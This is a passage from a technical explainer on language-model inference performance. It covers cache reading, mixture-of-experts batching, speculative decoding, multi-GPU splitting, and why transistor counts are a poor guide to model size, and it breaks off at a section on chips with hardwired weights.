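With the original cache, sixteen users together get four times the output of one. Going from 16 to 240 users would add only 22% more, because the chips would spend nearly all their time reading caches, and the caches for 240 users don't fit in memory anyway. Shrinking the cache more than quadruples the output at 240 users but barely changes the speed for one.

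DeepSeek's compressed attention also reduces the amount of cache to be read. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a cache of 70 KB per token for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, compared with 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. With 131,072 tokens of context and the bandwidth of one H100, reading the cache takes 2.7 milliseconds for DeepSeek-V3 and 20 for Llama. Erdil adds that the compression raises the arithmetic of attention about fourfold, so with long contexts these models can be limited by arithmetic where most others are still limited by memory bandwidth.

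### Mixture-of-experts models at small and large batches

When a mixture-of-experts model serves one user, the chip reads only the active weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active weights, so at 8 bits each the chip reads 37 GB per token instead of 671 GB. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider such models well suited to personal machines that have enough memory.

A second user's token usually needs different experts. If the router picks experts evenly and independently, the expected share of experts that a batch uses is

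1 − (1 − active experts ÷ total experts)^(batch size)

The expression in brackets is the chance that one token skips a given expert. Raising it to the power of the batch size gives the chance that every token skips that expert, in which case the chip doesn't have to read it. Mixtral sends each token to 2 of its 8 experts. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of its 256, plus one shared expert that every token uses. Erdil's version of the formula gives these amounts for the two models.

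| Batch size | Weights read, Mixtral 8×7B | Weights read, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 billion (28%) | 37 billion (6%) |
| 8 | 42 billion (90%) | 163 billion (24%) |
| 32 | 47 billion (100%) | 434 billion (65%) |
| 128 | 47 billion (100%) | 660 billion (98%) |

Eight people can share a chip running a dense model and each get almost the speed of a single user. With DeepSeek-V3, going from one user to eight makes each step 4.4 times longer, so a family or small office gains much less from sharing. Batching becomes efficient again only once the batch uses nearly all the experts, because more users then add almost no weights to read from memory.

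*MoESD* (2025) uses the same formula and finds that models that use a smaller share of their parameters for each token stay limited by memory up to larger batches. At a large batch, the chip reads all the weights but calculates with only the active ones for each token, so the memory and arithmetic limits meet at a batch size of b* × total parameters ÷ active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3 on H100s at 8 bits, this is 295 × 18, or about 5,300 simultaneous requests.

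Pope gets a smaller batch size of about 2,400, because he says DeepSeek activates 32 of 256 experts, while Zhao and colleagues give 8 plus the shared one. With 5,300 users at 8,192 tokens of text each, the caches would take about 3 TB, the memory of nearly forty H100s. Pope says serving users without batching can be up to a thousand times more expensive. On an H100, the formula gives a factor of about 295 for both DeepSeek-V3 and a dense model, because a single user's token requires reading only the active weights. Pope's calculation counts all the weights even for one user, which makes batching look more valuable for mixture-of-experts models.

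### Several tokens from one reading

Speculative decoding produces several tokens for each reading of the large model's weights. A small draft model writes the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them all in a single pass, as if they were a short prompt. The check uses arithmetic circuits that would otherwise be idle.

Erdil notes that the method produces text with exactly the same distribution as text from the large model alone. Suppose the draft model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it probability p. The software accepts the token with probability p ÷ q, or always if p is at least q. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens whose probability the draft model had set too low.

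If the software accepts each drafted token with probability a and the draft has k tokens, one pass of the large model produces (1 − a^k) ÷ (1 − a) tokens on average. With a at 0.8 and k at 4, that is 2.95. When Llama 3 8B drafts for Llama 3 70B and memory bandwidth limits both, each drafted token takes about a ninth of the large model's time. Four drafts and one check therefore take 1.46 times as long as an ordinary step, so generation is about twice as fast (2.95 ÷ 1.46). Erdil found acceptance rates between 0.7 and 0.9 for pairs of Llama models, so 0.8 is a realistic choice.

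Multi-token prediction builds drafting into the model. DeepSeek-V3 has a small extra module that predicts one token beyond the next. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that 85% to 90% of these extra tokens are accepted and that the model generates 1.8 times as many tokens per second. If drafting took no time, the speedup would be 1.85 to 1.9 times, so the overhead is small.

A high acceptance rate doesn't guarantee high speed, because drafting and checking also take time. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) makes this point after testing multi-token prediction with a Google Gemma 4 model, though only on one GPU with three prompts per type of task. The benefit of drafting also depends on spare arithmetic capacity. A service whose batch is already at b* has none, so checking four drafted tokens per user would make its steps about four times longer.

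Another reason mixture-of-experts models benefit less is that the large model has to read the experts chosen for each token it checks. If Mixtral's router picked experts at random, checking eight tokens at once would take more than seven of its eight experts on average and 3.5 times as much expert data as checking one. *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports an actual increase of about 3 times on a mathematics task, because consecutive tokens often use the same experts. *XShare* (2026) finds that the experts used by consecutive tokens overlap two to three times as much as those used by unrelated tokens. Even so, drafting just one token made the model Phi MoE 10% slower on mathematics.

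These results may make the method look worse than it usually is. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) compared predicted and measured times for a checking pass with a single user. It divided the time for an ordinary pass by the time for a checking pass, so a value of 1 would mean that the two took equally long. Counting bytes gave values that were too low by 0.06 for Mixtral and by 0.37 for Qwen3-235B, which has much smaller experts. A pass therefore spends time on more than reading weights, and this extra time matters a lot for models with small experts. According to *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), a program can group the tokens by expert and read each expert only once per pass, and without this grouping the estimates above would be too optimistic.

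### Splitting a model across chips

Several chips have more combined bandwidth than one, but whether this speeds up responses for a single user depends on how the model is split. If each chip holds some of the layers, the chips work one after another, so each token still takes as long as reading all the weights at one chip's bandwidth. Splitting by layers does make room for a larger model and can serve more users.

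Tensor parallelism splits every matrix instead. The chips read their parts at the same time, so eight chips finish reading in an eighth of the time. *SiFAR* (2026) notes that this can speed up decode even for a model that would fit on one GPU. But each chip then has only part of the result, and the chips must exchange and add up these parts before the calculation can continue.

When the network serves one user, the chips exchange small messages, so speed depends more on how long each message takes to arrive than on how many bytes a second the link can carry. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's paper, estimates that the link's bandwidth becomes the main problem only when the chips exchange more than about 10 MB at a time.

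Erdil's simplest model for a split dense model, with a batch no larger than b*, is

time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × delay per hop × 2 × (√GPUs − 1) + reading time on one GPU ÷ GPUs

The square root comes from how he slices the matrices. With many GPUs it is best to cut each matrix into a grid, so only about √GPUs of them take part in any one exchange. He assumes that the GPUs in an exchange form a ring and that the data travel around it twice, once to add up the partial results and once to distribute the total.

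More GPUs shorten the reading and lengthen the exchanges, so there is a fastest number. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives

fastest number of GPUs = (reading time on one GPU ÷ (layers × exchanges per layer × delay per hop))^(2/3)

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and its weights take up 140 GB at 16 bits. One H100 would need 41.8 milliseconds to read them if they fitted in its memory. Erdil assumes four exchanges per layer and 1 microsecond per hop, so the denominator is 80 × 4 × 1 microsecond, or 0.32 milliseconds. The ratio is 131, and raising it to the power of two-thirds gives 26 GPUs.

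| GPUs | Reading | Exchanges | Time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.9 ms | 0.3 ms | 21.2 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.2 ms | 1.2 ms | 6.4 ms | 156 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.2 ms | 236 |
| 64 | 0.7 ms | 4.5 ms | 5.1 ms | 195 |

Using 26 GPUs instead of 8 makes the model about 50% faster but takes more than three times the hardware. The model runs slower on 64 GPUs than on 26, and buying more H100s would not help. At the fastest point, exchanges between GPUs take more time than reading from memory.

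On one chip, doubling the memory bandwidth doubles the speed. For a large model on the best number of GPUs, Erdil's formula has speed growing roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling it adds about 26%. Halving the delay per hop would help more, adding nearly 60%. Erdil also derives a rule of thumb that a dense model's highest speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its parameter count. A model four times as large would then run at half the speed, provided it gets the larger number of GPUs that suits it.

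The weakest part of the 4.2-millisecond estimate is its assumed delay. Starting an exchange also takes a fixed time, which Erdil puts at 6.8 microseconds for the fastest method in NVIDIA's software. Over 320 exchanges, this adds 2.2 milliseconds and lowers the speed to about 156 tokens a second. Epoch AI gives 30 microseconds for another method in the same software, which would lower the speed to 72 tokens a second. Erdil's more detailed model includes fixed delays and assumes that the GPUs reach only 75% of their listed bandwidth. For Llama 3 70B at 8 bits, it gives a maximum of 152 tokens a second, compared with about 310 from the simple formula.

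The number of exchanges also depends on the method. SiFAR counts two per layer, one after attention and one after the feed-forward part. This is usual with a few GPUs, where every GPU takes part in every exchange. Erdil's count of four applies to the finer slicing that becomes worthwhile with many GPUs.

Davies and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, are much more optimistic. They assume three exchanges per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds on small systems and 1.5 microseconds on any system with more than 16 chips. With chips based on Blackwell, their estimate for Llama 3 70B with 4,096 tokens of text rises from 486 tokens a second on 8 chips to 2,100 on 128. Adding chips keeps helping up to that size because the assumed delay stops growing. They leave out software overhead and take their delays from specialised fast hardware, so their figures are better read as a target for designers than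 as a prediction for machines people can rent. They agree with Erdil that much of the additional bandwidth is wasted unless an exchange takes only about a microsecond.

Large mixture-of-experts services often place the experts on different chips, so they must send each token to the chips that hold its experts and back again. With many users, these messages are large enough for link bandwidth to matter. Zhao and colleagues calculated the best case for DeepSeek-V3 with one expert per device and 32 tokens per device in each step. Over network links of 50 GB/s, communication alone limits each user to 67 tokens a second. Over the 900 GB/s links inside one of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, the limit would be about 1,200, which they describe as purely theoretical.

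### Estimating the speed of any model

The calculation needs the model's total and active parameters, its file size and number of layers, and the chip's memory capacity, bandwidth and FLOP/s without sparsity.

1. Check that the weights, cache and overhead fit in memory. If they don't, work out how many chips they need.
2. For one user, multiply the active parameters by the bytes per weight and add the user's cache. Divide by the bandwidth to get the time per token. With tensor parallelism, divide by the combined bandwidth of all the chips.
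3. For several users, estimate how many weights the batch reads (all of them for a dense model) and add every user's cache. Compare the time for reading the weights with 2 × active parameters × batch size ÷ FLOP/s, keep the larger, and add the time for reading the caches.
4. For a model split by tensor parallelism, add layers × exchanges per layer × the time for one exchange. Ten microseconds per exchange is a cautious figure for a single server.
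5. If the software uses speculative decoding for one user, divide the time by 1.5 to 2 for a dense model and by less for a mixture-of-experts model.
6. For the wait before the first word, calculate 2 × active parameters × prompt tokens ÷ FLOP/s. If reading all the weights once takes longer than that, use the reading time.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion weights, of which 13 billion are active for each token. At 5 bits per weight, the model takes up 178 GB and fits on one Blackwell Ultra GPU with 288 GB of memory. The active weights take up 8.1 GB, which the GPU reads in 1.0 millisecond at 8 TB/s, so one user gets at most about 1,000 tokens a second, ignoring the time to read the cache. Processing a 10,000-token prompt requires 260 trillion operations, which take 52 milliseconds at the chip's 8-bit speed. Reading all the weights takes 22 milliseconds, so arithmetic determines how long the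 user waits for the prompt to be processed.

The estimated decode speed is probably too high by a factor of two or more. Erdil allows 4 microseconds to start each matrix multiplication on an H100. A model with 60 layers and four successive multiplications per layer would spend almost a millisecond per token just starting them, which is as much time as this GPU needs to read the weights. The same millisecond would hardly matter for a dense 70-billion-parameter model on one chip. The real speed is likely to fall further below the estimate when a model has fewer active weights or the memory is faster.

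## What transistor counts show, and why one weight is not one transistor

The estimates of size and speed used bytes, bandwidth and FLOP/s, not transistor counts. Transistors make up the memory cells that store each weight and the circuits that multiply by it. Storing one weight usually takes several transistors, and a multiplier takes hundreds or thousands. But the same multiplier can process billions of weights one after another, so the number of transistors on a chip doesn't determine how many weights it can run.

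### Storing a weight

The separate memory beside a processor, including HBM and VRAM, is DRAM. A DRAM cell stores one bit using one transistor and one capacitor, so an 8-bit weight takes eight transistors. The capacitor holds electric charge to represent 1 and is empty to represent 0, and the transistor connects it to a wire when the memory reads or writes the bit. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to rewrite every cell many times a second.

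SRAM, the fast memory on the processor chip, normally takes six transistors per bit, so an 8-bit weight takes 48. Four of the six form a loop with two stable states, one for 0 and one for 1, and the other two connect the loop to the wires. The loop needs no periodic rewriting and responds much faster than a capacitor.

Flash memory, the kind in phones and solid-state disks, can use less than one transistor per bit. Each cell is a transistor that traps charge, and the amount of charge changes the voltage at which the transistor switches on. If the memory can distinguish eight levels of charge, one transistor stores three bits. PCIM's *Final transistor count update of 2025*, a list of record-holding chips, includes a Micron flash module with 5.3 trillion transistors. The module stores 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits, which is about three bits per transistor. Flash is too slow to replace main memory,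 as the estimates for reading weights from disk showed.

| Memory | Transistors per bit | 4-bit weight | 8-bit weight | 16-bit weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, 3 bits per cell | 0.33 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| DRAM | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| SRAM | 6 | 24 | 48 | 96 |

These figures cover only the cells. Control circuits and error correction add more.

Storing the 70 billion weights of Llama 3 70B at 8 bits each takes 560 billion transistors in DRAM or 3.4 trillion in SRAM, compared with 70 billion if each weight took one transistor. An NVIDIA Hopper GPU has 80 billion transistors. Using all of them for SRAM cells would store only 1.7 billion 8-bit weights and leave none for computation.

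### Multiplying by a weight

A circuit multiplies binary numbers much as people do long multiplication on paper. For two 4-bit numbers, it first combines each bit of one with each bit of the other. This takes 16 AND gates, small circuits that output 1 only if both inputs are 1. The circuit then adds up the 16 resulting bits column by column.

The main component for this is the full adder, which takes three bits from one column and produces two, a sum bit and a carry for the next column. Each full adder reduces the number of bits by one. The product of two 4-bit numbers has eight bits, so reducing 16 bits to eight takes eight full adders. A standard layout also has four half adders, which take two bits and produce two.

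For two n-bit whole numbers, the same layout needs n² AND gates, n² − 2n full adders and n half adders. *Towards Cheaper Inference in Deep Networks with Lower Bit-Width Accumulators* (2024) counts an AND gate as one simple gate, a half adder as three and a full adder as seven. The total is

simple gates = n² + 7 × (n² − 2n) + 3n = 8n² − 11n

The usual simple gate for such counts, the NAND gate, has four transistors, which gives these estimates:

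| Multiplier for whole numbers | AND gates | Full adders | Half adders | Simple gates | Transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 16 | 8 | 4 | 84 | about 340 |
| 8-bit | 64 | 48 | 8 | 424 | about 1,700 |
| 16-bit | 256 | 224 | 16 | 1,872 | about 7,500 |

Halving the precision makes the multiplier four to five times smaller but only halves the memory. Commonly quoted counts are somewhat higher, at 3,000 transistors for 8 bits and 9,000 for 16, but are of the same order of magnitude.

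Most 16-bit models use floating-point numbers, which have a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a mantissa that holds the digits. To multiply two of them, a circuit adds the exponents and multiplies the mantissas. *Addition is All You Need for Energy-efficient Language Models* (2024) estimates about 584 gates for a 16-bit floating-point multiplier and 296 to 325 for an 8-bit one, depending on how the format divides its bits between exponent and mantissa.

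The 16-bit figure looks too low. A 16-bit floating-point number has an 11-bit mantissa, so multiplying two mantissas produces 121 bits that the circuit has to reduce to 22. That takes 99 full adders, but the paper's formula includes only 18. At the paper's rate of 11 gates per full adder, adding the missing 81 raises the total to about 1,500 gates, or 6,000 transistors. A rule of thumb from an online forum gives 5,000 NAND gates, or 20,000 transistors. A complete unit also has to round results, handle special cases and store intermediate values, which may explain part of the difference. A range of 6,000 to 20,000 transistors is accurate enough here, since either end is thousands of times the shortcut's figure.

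The hardware also has to add each product to a running sum. Van Baalen, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference*, counted the gates in complete multiply-add units. The product of two 8-bit whole numbers takes 15 bits, and they allow 12 more so that the sum of 4,096 products can't overflow. The vectors in Llama 3 8B are also 4,096 numbers long.

"FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference" reports that an 8-bit floating-point unit needs 53% more gates than an 8-bit integer unit if the floating-point unit keeps its running sum in 16 bits, and 183% more if it uses 32 bits. The floating-point multiplier alone can be smaller, because its mantissas are short. The extra gates are mostly used to align numbers of different scales before adding them. Two weights with the same number of bits can therefore need quite different amounts of circuitry.

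*INT v.s. FP* (2025) models the chip area of complete matrix-multiplication units at equal speed. Compared with an 8-bit floating-point unit, an 8-bit integer unit takes 0.79 times the area, a 4-bit floating-point unit 0.54 times and a 4-bit integer unit 0.38 times. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit integers cuts the unit's area by about half, while the multiplier alone would shrink to a fifth of its size. This is probably because the circuits for adding and scaling shrink less than the multipliers.

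Giving each weight in Llama 3 8B its own 8-bit multiplier would take 13.6 trillion transistors, as many as 170 Hopper GPUs have, not counting storage. A circuit that multiplies by a fixed number is much smaller, so chips with built-in weights are conceivable. A general-purpose chip must be able to multiply by any weight, so its designers have the weights share multipliers.

### How billions of weights share a multiplier

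An accelerator loads weights into its arithmetic circuits as needed, so each circuit can handle different weights after every calculation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 495 trillion multiply-adds. Its clock runs at roughly 1.8 billion cycles a second, so it must have about 270,000 circuits that each complete one multiply-add per cycle. When Llama 3 8B generates a token, each circuit handles about 30,000 weights. A model with 70 billion weights would need more memory and more time, but it could run on the same circuits, with each handling about 260,000 weights per token.

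A single multiplier, made of 6,000 to 20,000 transistors, would be enough to run Llama 3 8B. At 1.8 billion weights a second, it would take 4.4 seconds to get through all 8 billion weights for each token. At 16 bits per weight, it would need 3.6 GB of data a second, less than a good solid-state disk can supply. The machine would be far too slow for a conversation, but it would produce the same text as an H100, apart from small rounding differences. With 270,000 multipliers, the arithmetic for each token would take 16 microseconds.

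Adding transistors to the arithmetic circuits can therefore make a model run faster if the memory can supply data fast enough, but it doesn't allow a larger model to fit in memory.

Multipliers use only a small share of the H100's transistors. At 6,000 transistors each, its 270,000 multipliers take 1.6 billion, or 2% of the total. At 20,000 each, they take 7%. The rest are in adders, on-chip memory, control circuits, connections to other chips and arithmetic units for other kinds of numbers. Designers could divide the same number of transistors very differently, so the total measures even arithmetic speed only indirectly.

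### The transistors that chip counts leave out

The H100's published count of 80 billion transistors covers only the processor. Its 80 GB of memory is on separate chips. At one transistor per bit, the memory cells take 640 billion transistors, eight times as many as the processor has. Comparing the model's weights with the published count therefore leaves out the transistors that store those weights.

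A supercomputer shows the same imbalance on a larger scale. The computer scientist John Gustafson estimated that China's Sunway TaihuLight, the world's fastest in 2016, had about 400 trillion transistors in its processors and 12,000 trillion in its DRAM, which would put 97% of the total in memory.

The machine's specifications support this estimate. *Sunway TaihuLight*, a page of technical notes, lists 40,960 nodes and a total memory of 1,310.72 GB. The unit must be a misprint for TB, because GB would give each node only 32 MB. With TB, each node has 32 GB, and the machine has about 10.5 quadrillion bits. Error-correction bits and control circuits could account for much of the difference from 12 quadrillion. Even without counting those, memory has 96% of the transistors.

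Transistor totals for whole machines also depend on which kinds of memory they include. *The First Exa-Transistor Computer* (2021), by a processor engineer, puts Japan's Fugaku supercomputer at about 10^18 transistors, roughly 80 times as many as TaihuLight. The same article estimates that a billion phones, each with 32 GB of storage, contain 300 × 10^18 transistors in total. Since 32 GB is 256 billion bits, this assumes about one transistor per bit. If each flash transistor stored three bits, the phones would have only a third as many.

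A high transistor count doesn't mean that a device can calculate. The Micron flash module is built to store data, yet it has 25 times as many transistors as the 208 billion that PCIM lists for NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

### Transistors per weight on five chips

The shortcut is sound only if dividing a chip's transistor count by the number of weights it can hold gives about the same result for every chip. The next table shows this calculation for 8-bit weights. PCIM gives the transistor counts for Apple's M3 Ultra and Cerebras's WSE-3, and the other figures come from the manufacturers. The memory listed for Apple's chip is the largest amount offered at launch. The last column adds one transistor per bit for any separate DRAM.

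| Chip | Main store for weights | Published transistors | Memory | Transistors per 8-bit weight | Including separate memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M3 Ultra | separate DRAM | 184 billion | 512 GB | 0.36 | 8.4 |
| NVIDIA H100 | separate DRAM (HBM) | 80 billion | 80 GB | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 | separate DRAM (VRAM) | 92 billion | 32 GB | 2.9 | 10.9 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | SRAM on the chip | 4 trillion | 44 GB | 91 | 91 |
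| Groq's first chip | SRAM on the chip | 26.8 billion | 0.23 GB | 117 | 117 |

The H100 has exactly one transistor for each 8-bit weight its memory can hold, but the ratios for the other chips range from about a third to more than a hundred. Someone who uses the shortcut would expect Llama 3 70B to fit on three of Groq's chips, but at 8 bits it needs more than 300. They would also expect an M3 Ultra with 512 GB to hold at most 184 billion weights, when the actual limit at 8 bits is nearly three times as high, before allowing for the cache and other programs.

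The ratios for Cerebras and Groq are large because their chips store weights in SRAM, which uses at least 48 transistors per 8-bit weight, six for each bit. The WSE-3's 44 GB of SRAM cells account for about 2.1 trillion transistors, just over half of the chip's total. On Groq's chip, the cells account for 11 billion, or 41%. The other transistors do the arithmetic and move the data.

For chips with separate memory, the ratio has no such lower limit, because designers can change the amount of memory next to the processor without changing the processor's transistor count. Apple also sold the M3 Ultra with 96 GB of memory, which gives the same processor 1.9 transistors per 8-bit weight instead of 0.36. Blackwell Ultra has the same 208 billion transistors as the standard Blackwell GPU, but its extra memory lowers the ratio from 1.1 to 0.7.

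NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs stay fairly close to one transistor per byte of memory. Rubin, with 336 billion transistors and 288 GB, has a ratio of 1.2. This helps explain why the shortcut of counting one transistor per weight can seem to work. By that method, Kimi K3 needs nine Rubin chips, close to the ten needed to hold its weights at 8 bits, but the two estimates no longer match at other precisions. NVIDIA has increased transistor counts and memory at roughly similar rates, but storing weights doesn't require that pattern to continue.

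### What a transistor count is good for

Transistor counts mostly indicate chip area. Chips from similar manufacturing processes have similar numbers of transistors per square millimetre, so a higher count usually means a larger chip. The WSE-3 has 50 times as many transistors as the H100 mainly because it is a whole silicon wafer with about 57 times the area. Between processes, counts also reflect how densely the transistors are packed. Hopper has 80 billion transistors, while its predecessor Ampere had 54 billion on nearly the same area, according to Liu and Wong's IEEE Spectrum article.

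Within one family of chips, the transistor count is also a rough guide to arithmetic capacity. Blackwell Ultra has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100 and about 2.5 times its speed on 8-bit numbers. The match was much worse a generation earlier, when Hopper had 1.5 times as many transistors as Ampere but 3.2 times its speed on 16-bit numbers, partly because NVIDIA devoted more of the chip to matrix multiplication. Predicting Hopper's speed from its transistor count would have been wrong by a factor of two, which is still a far smaller error than the shortcut gives for model size on Groq's chip.

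Engineers use counts in a similar way when they compare circuits for the same task. Van Baalen and colleagues treat area and power as proportional to the number of simple gates. They call this a first-order approximation and warn that the relative results can change once engineers lay out the circuit. To compare 8-bit floating-point numbers with 8-bit integers, they also cite another group's more detailed design work, which estimated that floating point reduces performance by 40%. Their own gate count also favors integers, though gate count and performance are different measures.

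Power is harder to judge from transistor counts across chip generations. *The First Exa-Transistor Computer* reports that its author's first processor, from 1984, had 100,000 transistors and drew 10 watts, while his largest had 200 million and drew 4 watts.

Cost comparisons also need to separate memory from logic. In an undated blog post, Cadence, which makes chip-design software, reports that the price per transistor was falling by 39% a year for DRAM and flash but by only 21% a year for other chips. The average was 37%, close to the figure for memory, because memory accounts for most of the transistors sold. Applying that average to a GPU would greatly overstate how fast its transistors became cheaper. These rates are probably several years old, and memory prices can also rise, so they shouldn't serve as a forecast for today.

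### Transistors, neurons and synapses

People who try to predict when computers will match human abilities often compare hardware with the brain. A transistor is not equivalent to a neuron, because a transistor is a single switch, while a neuron typically has a thousand or more connections to other neurons, called synapses. The H100's 80 billion transistors therefore don't make it comparable to a human brain, even though the usual estimate for the brain is a similar number of neurons, 86 billion.

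In 2025, people on an online forum argued over a passage in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares noted that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even unusually fast neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. They concluded that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person, even if it took "1,000 transistor operations" to do the work of one firing. At a billion switches a second, the calculation is 1 billion ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000.

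Critics took a transistor operation to mean one transistor switching once. By that definition, 1,000 is far too low. If a neuron has 1,000 synapses and each needs just one FLOP per firing, the total is 1,000 FLOPs, each involving thousands of transistors. Defenders of the passage took the phrase to mean sequential clock cycles, and any number of transistors can work in parallel during each cycle. One defender estimated that a floating-point multiplication takes around eight cycles, so 1,000 cycles allow more than a hundred multiplications in a row.

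The arithmetic is correct under the defenders' reading, which is probably what the book meant. But that reading only concerns how fast a chain of steps could run if there were enough hardware to do everything else in parallel. The critics were asking how much hardware that would take, and the 1,000-cycle figure doesn't give that amount.

One participant tried to estimate the hardware by imagining 7,000 neurons, all connected to each other. They treated each round of firing as the multiplication of two 7,000 by 7,000 matrices, which would take about 700 billion FLOPs, or nearly a millisecond on an H100. This overstates the work by a factor of 7,000, because the neurons' activity at one moment is a single row of numbers, like one token in decode. A round therefore takes 98 million FLOPs. The H100 would need about 29 microseconds to read the 49 million weights at 16 bits, far longer than it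 would need for the arithmetic.

Forecasters use estimates of the whole brain's computing power to judge how much hardware human-level AI might need. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on this question, connects these estimates to its research on AI timelines. It reasons that the hardware needed to run a system is related to the hardware needed to train it.

A low estimate starts from about 10^14 synapses, each passing on 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If one signal counts as one FLOP, the brain performs 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Supporters of this estimate treat 10^14 FLOP/s as a generous upper limit on what human-level AI needs, because a computer wouldn't have to imitate the brain's individual cells. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes far more computation than multiplying two numbers directly, and they expect the same to be true of simulating neurons. An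 H100 performs ten times the 10^14 figure in 16-bit operations per second, and a good gaming card from 2022 comes close to 10^14 FLOP/s.

Others think one FLOP per signal is much too low. Synapses also change as the brain learns, through chemical processes that could take many more operations to describe. Allowing 1,000 FLOPs per synapse per second raises the total to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Another critic accepts the 10^14 figure but denies that a gaming card could use its speed. A mind working on one thought at a time is like decode for a single user, so memory bandwidth would be the limit. If each signal requires reading one byte from memory, the hardware has to read 10^14 bytes a second. A card can read only 10^12, so the job would take a hundred cards. The same critic adds that neurons connect to only a small share of their neighbours, and that a GPU handles such sparse connections less well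 than the brain does. Filling in the missing connections with zeros would raise the work to about 10^17 FLOP/s.

Supporters of the low estimate answer that the brain's knowledge might take up only about 10 GB. They assume that a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores roughly what a 2022 language model did, and scale up. A card that reads 1,000 GB a second could then read all of it 100 times a second. The critic responds that a compressed copy of the knowledge isn't the same as a circuit that can use it efficiently. Other readers point out that the comparison assumes a 2022 language model already stored everything that human language ability needs, which is close to what the estimate is supposed to show.

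This disagreement about memory is as important as the one about FLOP/s. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses takes 100 TB, the memory of 1,250 H100s, while 10 GB fits on an ordinary graphics card. The synapse count is better established, but nobody knows how many stored numbers a machine would need to do the same work as those synapses.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, give a high estimate of 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain, which is one million to ten million times the low estimate. At 16 bits and full speed, matching the low estimate would take a tenth of an H100, and matching theirs would take 100,000 to a million H100s.

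They allow for a machine needing more or less computation than a brain, giving an 80% chance that human-level AI will need an amount within four orders of magnitude of their figure. Even the bottom of that range, 10^16 FLOP/s, is a hundred times the low estimate's maximum. Their estimate has a large effect on their forecast. They give only a 16% chance that such an AI will cost less than $25 an hour to run by 2043, based on this range and their expectation that hardware will become at most about a hundred times more efficient within 15 years.

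The choice of estimate can also change a forecast about software. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* takes a human lifetime of learning to be 10^24 FLOPs, or 10^15 FLOP/s over 30 years (about a billion seconds). It assumes 10^29 FLOPs for training GPT-6, and uses the 100,000-fold difference as part of its argument that software still has a lot of room to improve. With Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's lower figure of 10^20 FLOP/s, the same 30 years would also take 10^29 FLOPs, and the difference would disappear.

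## Chips with a model's weights built into the circuit

A chip made for a single model doesn't need circuits that can multiply by any weight, so its designers can build the weights in permanently. The best-known example, Taalas's HC1, has about 6.6 transistors per weight, even though one transistor per weight should be a better estimate for this kind of chip than for any other.

Wright, Wang and colleagues trace the idea to the 1980s in *Physical Foundation Models* (2026). In *Hardware for Machine Learning* (2018), Vivienne Sze of MIT estimated what it would take to hardwire the convolution layers of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. These layers, which scan an image for patterns, have 2.3 million weights. Sze used the area of an existing vision chip with about a million logic gates and 150 kB of memory as her budget. Those gates would make only 10,000 fixed-weight multipliers,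 so by her figures, hardwiring every weight would take 230 times the area. Storing the weights at 8 bits each would take only about 15 times the chip's memory. Sze concluded that such networks need programmable chips.

Her figures imply 100 gates, or about 400 transistors, per fixed 8-bit weight, roughly a quarter of what an ordinary 8-bit multiplier uses. All 2.3 million weights would need 920 million transistors, which was far too many for a small vision chip in 2018 but is only about 1% of the number in a Hopper GPU. At the same rate, Llama 3.1 8B would need 3.2 trillion transistors, equal to the total in 40 Hopper GPUs.

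### Multiplying by a number that never changes

Multiplying a binary number by 4 moves its digits two places to the left, which takes wires but no gates. Multiplying by 3 takes one addition, because 3x = 2x + x. A circuit that multiplies by one fixed weight needs only the gates for that weight, instead of all the gates an ordinary multiplier needs to handle any possible weight.

The 4-bit floating-point format in the gpt-oss models suits such circuits well. Apart from its sign and a shared scale factor, a weight can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Every nonzero value is a power of two, or three times a power of two, so multiplying by a weight takes at most one addition. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the average circuit at 42.5 transistors, about a sixth as many as in an ordinary multiplier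 for this format.

The same paper also gives a figure of more than 200 transistors per hardwired 4-bit weight. This larger figure is for a multiply-add unit, which also adds the product to the others. A typical output number in gpt-oss-120b is the sum of 2,880 products, so it takes almost one addition per weight. Liu and colleagues don't break down the 200, but addition probably explains most of the difference between the two figures. An 8-bit adder takes about 220 transistors if each full adder takes 28, as in the earlier circuit counts, and fewer in a more compact design.

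Fixing the weights therefore greatly reduces the number of transistors needed for multiplication but only slightly reduces the number needed for addition. A chip with only a few transistors per weight has to share its adders among weights.

### What HC1's transistors do

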